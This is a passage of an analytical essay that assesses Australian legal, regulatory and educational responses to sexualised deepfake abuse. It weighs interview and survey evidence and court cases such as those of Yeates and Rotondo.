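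### Clearer offences

None of the ten perpetrators had faced punishment. Flynn and colleagues suggest that governments consider making it a crime to create, possess or threaten to make sexualised deepfakes, as well as to share them. They think the law "sends a powerful message" about what a society will tolerate.

The interviews don't show that a gap in the law was the problem. In April 2024, Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott wrote in an article for the news service 360info that Australian law already covered sharing or threatening to share a sexualised deepfake of an adult everywhere except Tasmania. Making one was clearly a crime only in Victoria. All ten perpetrators had shared their images, so most of them had probably already broken the law, and nobody had enforced it. In the same article, Flynn and her colleagues called for better training for investigators. The interviews support that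 proposal more directly than they support new offences, since three victims had gone to the police without success.

The case for banning creation, even without sharing, is mainly moral. Many people would say that making a fake nude of someone is wrong even if nobody else ever sees it, and no interview study could prove or disprove that. The 360info article adds a practical argument that companies would find it harder to advertise nudify apps if making the images were illegal. This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence for it.

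A ban on possession would go further. Flynn and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no law punished people for possessing or seeking out sexualised deepfakes of adults. South Korea looks like an exception. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) report in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* that people there can get up to three years in prison just for viewing non-consensual intimate images.

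Umbach's team also has some early evidence on whether such laws work. In May and June 2023 they surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries, and 1.8% admitted having made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography. The rate was 2.4% in Australia, where some states already had relevant laws, and 0.3% in Belgium, which had none. The abuse persisted in countries with specific laws, which the researchers took as a sign that the laws did not deter people enough.

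The survey can't show that the laws had no effect. Umbach and colleagues had no figures from before the laws, and a country may pass a law because the abuse is common there. They asked about everything respondents had done since turning 18, so some of the acts probably happened before the laws existed. Even if a law halved the abuse, many people could still admit to it.

The researchers point out that a law deters people only if they know about it and courts punish those who break it. In 2023, only 28% of respondents knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and prosecutions were rare. So the survey mostly covers laws that few people had heard of and few police forces used.

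### The first sentence under Australia's federal law

Australia's parliament made sharing sexualised deepfakes a federal crime in 2024, after the interviews. Information Age's *Deepfake creator jailed over sexualised images* (2026) describes an aggravated offence for people who also created the material they shared. On that description, someone who makes a deepfake but doesn't share it commits no federal crime, so the law does only part of what Flynn wants. States can go further. South Australia now criminalises both creating and distributing humiliating, degrading or invasive deepfakes, according to Stevens, a solicitor.

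William Yeates, a 20-year-old from Adelaide, was the first person sentenced under the federal law. He had taken photos from a teenager's social media account, turned them into sexual images and videos, and posted them on X and an adult website. He pleaded guilty to two counts of the new offence, which carries up to seven years in prison, and to three other charges covering harassment and publishing personal data.

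On 27 October 2026, Judge Anne Barnett sentenced him to two years and three months, The Queenslander's *‘Degrading’* (2026) reported. She suspended the whole term on condition that he behave well for three years, with a $500 bond. He must also pay his victim's medical expenses.

IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) said in its headline that the judge had found "no malicious motive". The Queenslander's report quotes the judge at length but mentions no such finding. Tech Times UK's *Man Who Used AI to Turn Teen Girl's Graduation Photo Into Pornography* (2026) reports her saying that Yeates had used online platforms "to humiliate, degrade and harass the victim", which suggests malice.

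The two reports don't strictly contradict each other. The judge also said that Yeates had become obsessed with the victim and irrationally believed they were in a relationship. The judge could have thought he acted out of obsession rather than spite and still held him responsible for humiliating the victim, though a headline is weak evidence of what a judge decided.

She reportedly spared him jail because of his youth, guilty plea, remorse, clean record, treatment and good prospects of rehabilitation. She also considered his mental health. A lack of malice was not among the reported reasons. Since his arrest, doctors had diagnosed him with autism, compulsive sexual behaviour disorder and an adjustment disorder. Those diagnoses may help explain why he did it, so his motive could have affected the sentence indirectly.

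Yeates's motives don't fit neatly into Flynn's four categories. Obsession isn't among them, and the diagnosis of compulsive sexual behaviour suggests that sexual gratification may have played a part. But the judge also said that online content promoting the influencer Andrew Tate had led Yeates to forums where men routinely objectified women. This is close to what male peer support theory would predict, and Yeates was not part of Flynn's sample.

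### How other offenders fared

Antonio Rotondo, a 56-year-old from Brisbane, made fakes of women and girls and sent some of the fakes to a private school that the victims attended or had attended. Police arrested him in October 2023, before the federal offence existed, so prosecutors used the older offences of stalking, distributing intimate images and distributing child exploitation material. They presumably used Queensland's Criminal Code, which contains offences with these names.

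| | Yeates | Rotondo |
|---|---|---|
| Age at sentence | 20 | 56 |
| Plea | Guilty | Not guilty |
| Convictions | 5 | 17 |
| Reported motive | Obsession with the victim | "Fun", in his own words |
| Remorse | Apologised in court | None, according to the judge |
| Sentence | Two years and three months, suspended | Two years, already served in custody before sentencing |

Rotondo told police that making the images was like having "X-ray vision glasses". That sounds more like Nova's excitement at what the tools could do than like Eugene's revenge, but Rotondo still went to prison. He also said that every woman should live in fear of deepfakes, so he probably didn't make the images only for "fun".

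Yeates received the longer sentence, but only Rotondo spent two years in custody. Age, plea and remorse could explain this without motive playing a part. The men also faced different charges in different states, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one factor.

In a third case, the motive was part of the crime. Benjamin Jomaa committed sextortion by sending women AI-manipulated sexual images to force them to send him real ones. Farid reports in *'Sinister, threatening, vulgar'* that a New South Wales court jailed him for more than two years. The judge read out near-identical messages that he had sent to eight women. Courts can hardly ignore such a motive, because the threat and the demand make the act blackmail.

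Prevention depends more on whether cases like these deter other people. The federal law didn't deter Yeates, who committed his offences between October 2024 and February 2025. But one offender proves little, because the people a law deters don't appear in court.

More worryingly, about two years passed before the first offender was sentenced. In Umbach's 2026 survey, 3.5% of Australian adults admitted the abuse, which would amount to roughly 700,000 people nationally. Even if the true number were a tenth of that, and even allowing for prosecutions under state law, a perpetrator's chance of punishment would be tiny. If Flynn is right that impunity makes the abuse seem harmless, a handful of well-publicised cases may not change much.

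Regulators can also seek fines without a criminal trial. In *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025), Australia's online safety regulator sued Rotondo under the Online Safety Act 2021. He admitted breaking the Act, and the Federal Court of Australia ordered him to pay $343,500. In *Prof McGlynn's Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, the legal scholar Clare McGlynn (2025) writes that the judge relied on her evidence in finding that civil penalties can deter other people, though that evidence was expert opinion rather than a measurement of deterrence. Rotondo had earlier defied a court order to stop publishing the images, and was separately fined $25,000 for doing so.

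### Making the tools harder to find

Flynn and colleagues say one of their most pressing findings is how easy deepfake tools are to find. They want countries to work together to limit which tools are available, how they appear in search results and how companies advertise them. They also want platforms to remove apps that help people commit crimes, and developers to be accountable for what they build.

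The interviews support the starting point, since perpetrators had found what they needed through an ordinary web search or an app. The researchers also cite a Google search for free apps of this kind that returned about 712,000 results. This is a poor measure of access, because the total would include news stories and warnings about the apps, and a perpetrator needs only one working website.

Whether restrictions would reduce the abuse depends on what people do when their first search fails. Someone who is only curious might give up. Jesse, who was furious with his ex and had a friend paying for editing apps, probably wouldn't have. Rotondo would have been even harder to stop, because he lived in the Philippines at the time and ran some of the websites where he posted the images. InDaily Queensland's *Mum speaks out after deepfake nudes sent to prestigious school* (2026) describes him as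 a former software developer. Limits on tools would therefore probably work best on people with the weakest motives. They could still prevent a lot of abuse if Flynn is right that easy tools draw in people who otherwise wouldn't commit it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the effort required deters people. In their 2023 survey, Umbach and colleagues found that 6.2% of adults had watched deepfake pornography of a celebrity, while 0.6% had made any of an ordinary person. The researchers noted that behaviour needing more time, skill or money was rarer. But respondents also thought watching was the least bad of the behaviours in the survey, so moral disapproval could explain part of the gap.

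Between the 2023 and 2026 surveys, as the tools improved, the share of respondents who admitted the abuse rose from 2.4% to 3.5% in Australia but stayed at 2.6% in the United States. If easier tools had turned many more people into perpetrators, the American figure should have risen too. However, each figure rests on only a few dozen people who admitted the abuse, and the questions weren't identical, so a moderate rise could easily have gone unnoticed.

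Better evidence would be a fall in the use of nudify apps after a government restricted them, without a matching rise in the use of other tools. Another approach is to sabotage the AI that people use to make these images. According to Information Age, the Australian Federal Police announced in late 2025 that they were working on a way to do this with experts at Monash University. Police said it "could" turn the tables on offenders, which is not yet evidence that it works.

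### Warnings and screening

Flynn and colleagues also suggest that search engines show warnings when people look for this material. The idea comes from Brigham and colleagues rather than from Flynn's interviews. Brigham and colleagues surveyed Americans in 2024 and found that people were more accepting of searching for and viewing sexualised deepfakes than of making them. They proposed warnings about the harm this does.

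The interviews give some reason to doubt that a warning about harm would be enough. Malik and Idris already knew that deepfakes could hurt people, so they would have learned nothing new from it. They might have found it harder to dismiss a message that "it was a joke" is no defence, or that police can charge the person who shares the image. Umbach and colleagues suggest putting warnings in the tools, about either the harm to victims or the possible punishment.

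Neither Flynn's team nor Umbach's tested a warning. A search company could test one fairly easily by showing it to a random half of the people who search for nudify apps and counting how many in each group click through. It could also compare a warning about harm with one about the law.

Flynn and colleagues think pornography sites should screen for deepfakes too. They reason that most sexualised deepfakes already break the rules of any site that claims to host only consensual material. Some victims found their images on such sites, and Yeates posted his fakes on one. But the perpetrators interviewed most often sent images directly to people or shared them in private chats. Jesse was tempted to use pornography sites but decided against it, and screening would not have affected his workplace chat groups. According to the 360info article, people can also share deepfakes on encrypted services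 such as WhatsApp without fear of moderation.

Even where platforms can see the images, they may act too late. According to the 360info article, X removed a fake sexual image of Taylor Swift in early 2024 only after people had viewed it more than 47 million times. Screening images before publication would avoid that delay, but a site would need to recognise fakes of people far less famous than Swift.

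### Education about jokes and curiosity

Flynn and colleagues want education to address the motives they heard about, especially curiosity, pride in making something, and approval from friends. They criticise earlier campaigns about sexting and image-based sexual abuse for blaming victims and reinforcing gender stereotypes. Advice not to send nudes also doesn't protect people from deepfakes.

This proposal follows fairly closely from the interviews. Louis said nobody told him not to send his fakes, so it makes sense to encourage friends to object. But a couple of members of Deon's group did object, and the others overruled them. A campaign would therefore have to persuade more than one or two people in each group, or give those who object something more effective to say. Flynn and colleagues call for "positive and respectful peer group cultures" without explaining how to create them.

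Umbach and colleagues also recommend education about the harm to victims and the consequences for perpetrators. They would prioritise boys and men, because the men in their survey judged the abuse less harshly than the women did. That difference makes it sensible to target men, but it doesn't show that education changes what they do.

Education could also backfire. Some people who are unsure about campaigns on nudify apps, or oppose them, fear that the campaigns would make young people curious enough to try one. This worry is reasonable given Flynn's finding that curiosity was part of how several perpetrators started. The objection was probably stronger in 2023, when few people knew much about deepfake pornography. As the apps become more familiar, fewer people will first hear of them from a campaign. A campaign can also discuss consent and the law without explaining where to find the tools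 or how they work.

A proper trial would need to follow people long enough to see whether they make or share fewer images. Asking them right after a lesson whether deepfakes are wrong would mostly show whether they had paid attention to it.

Schools are the obvious place to teach this, but all ten perpetrators in Flynn's research were adults. In a May 2026 statement published by Monash University, she called for tighter regulation of AI tools and "robust digital safety built directly into our workplaces and educational environments". Including workplaces would reach people who left school long before nudify apps existed.

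The evidence for focusing on workplaces comes mostly from her other research. The university cites a national study in which one in seven Australian adults admitted to using technology to harass someone at work. The study covers much more than deepfakes, so it shows that employers have a broader problem but doesn't show that workplace training would reduce deepfake abuse. Jesse, the clearest workplace case among the ten perpetrators, was his victim's boss. A policy against what he did would have needed someone above him to enforce it and a way for her to complain without going through him.
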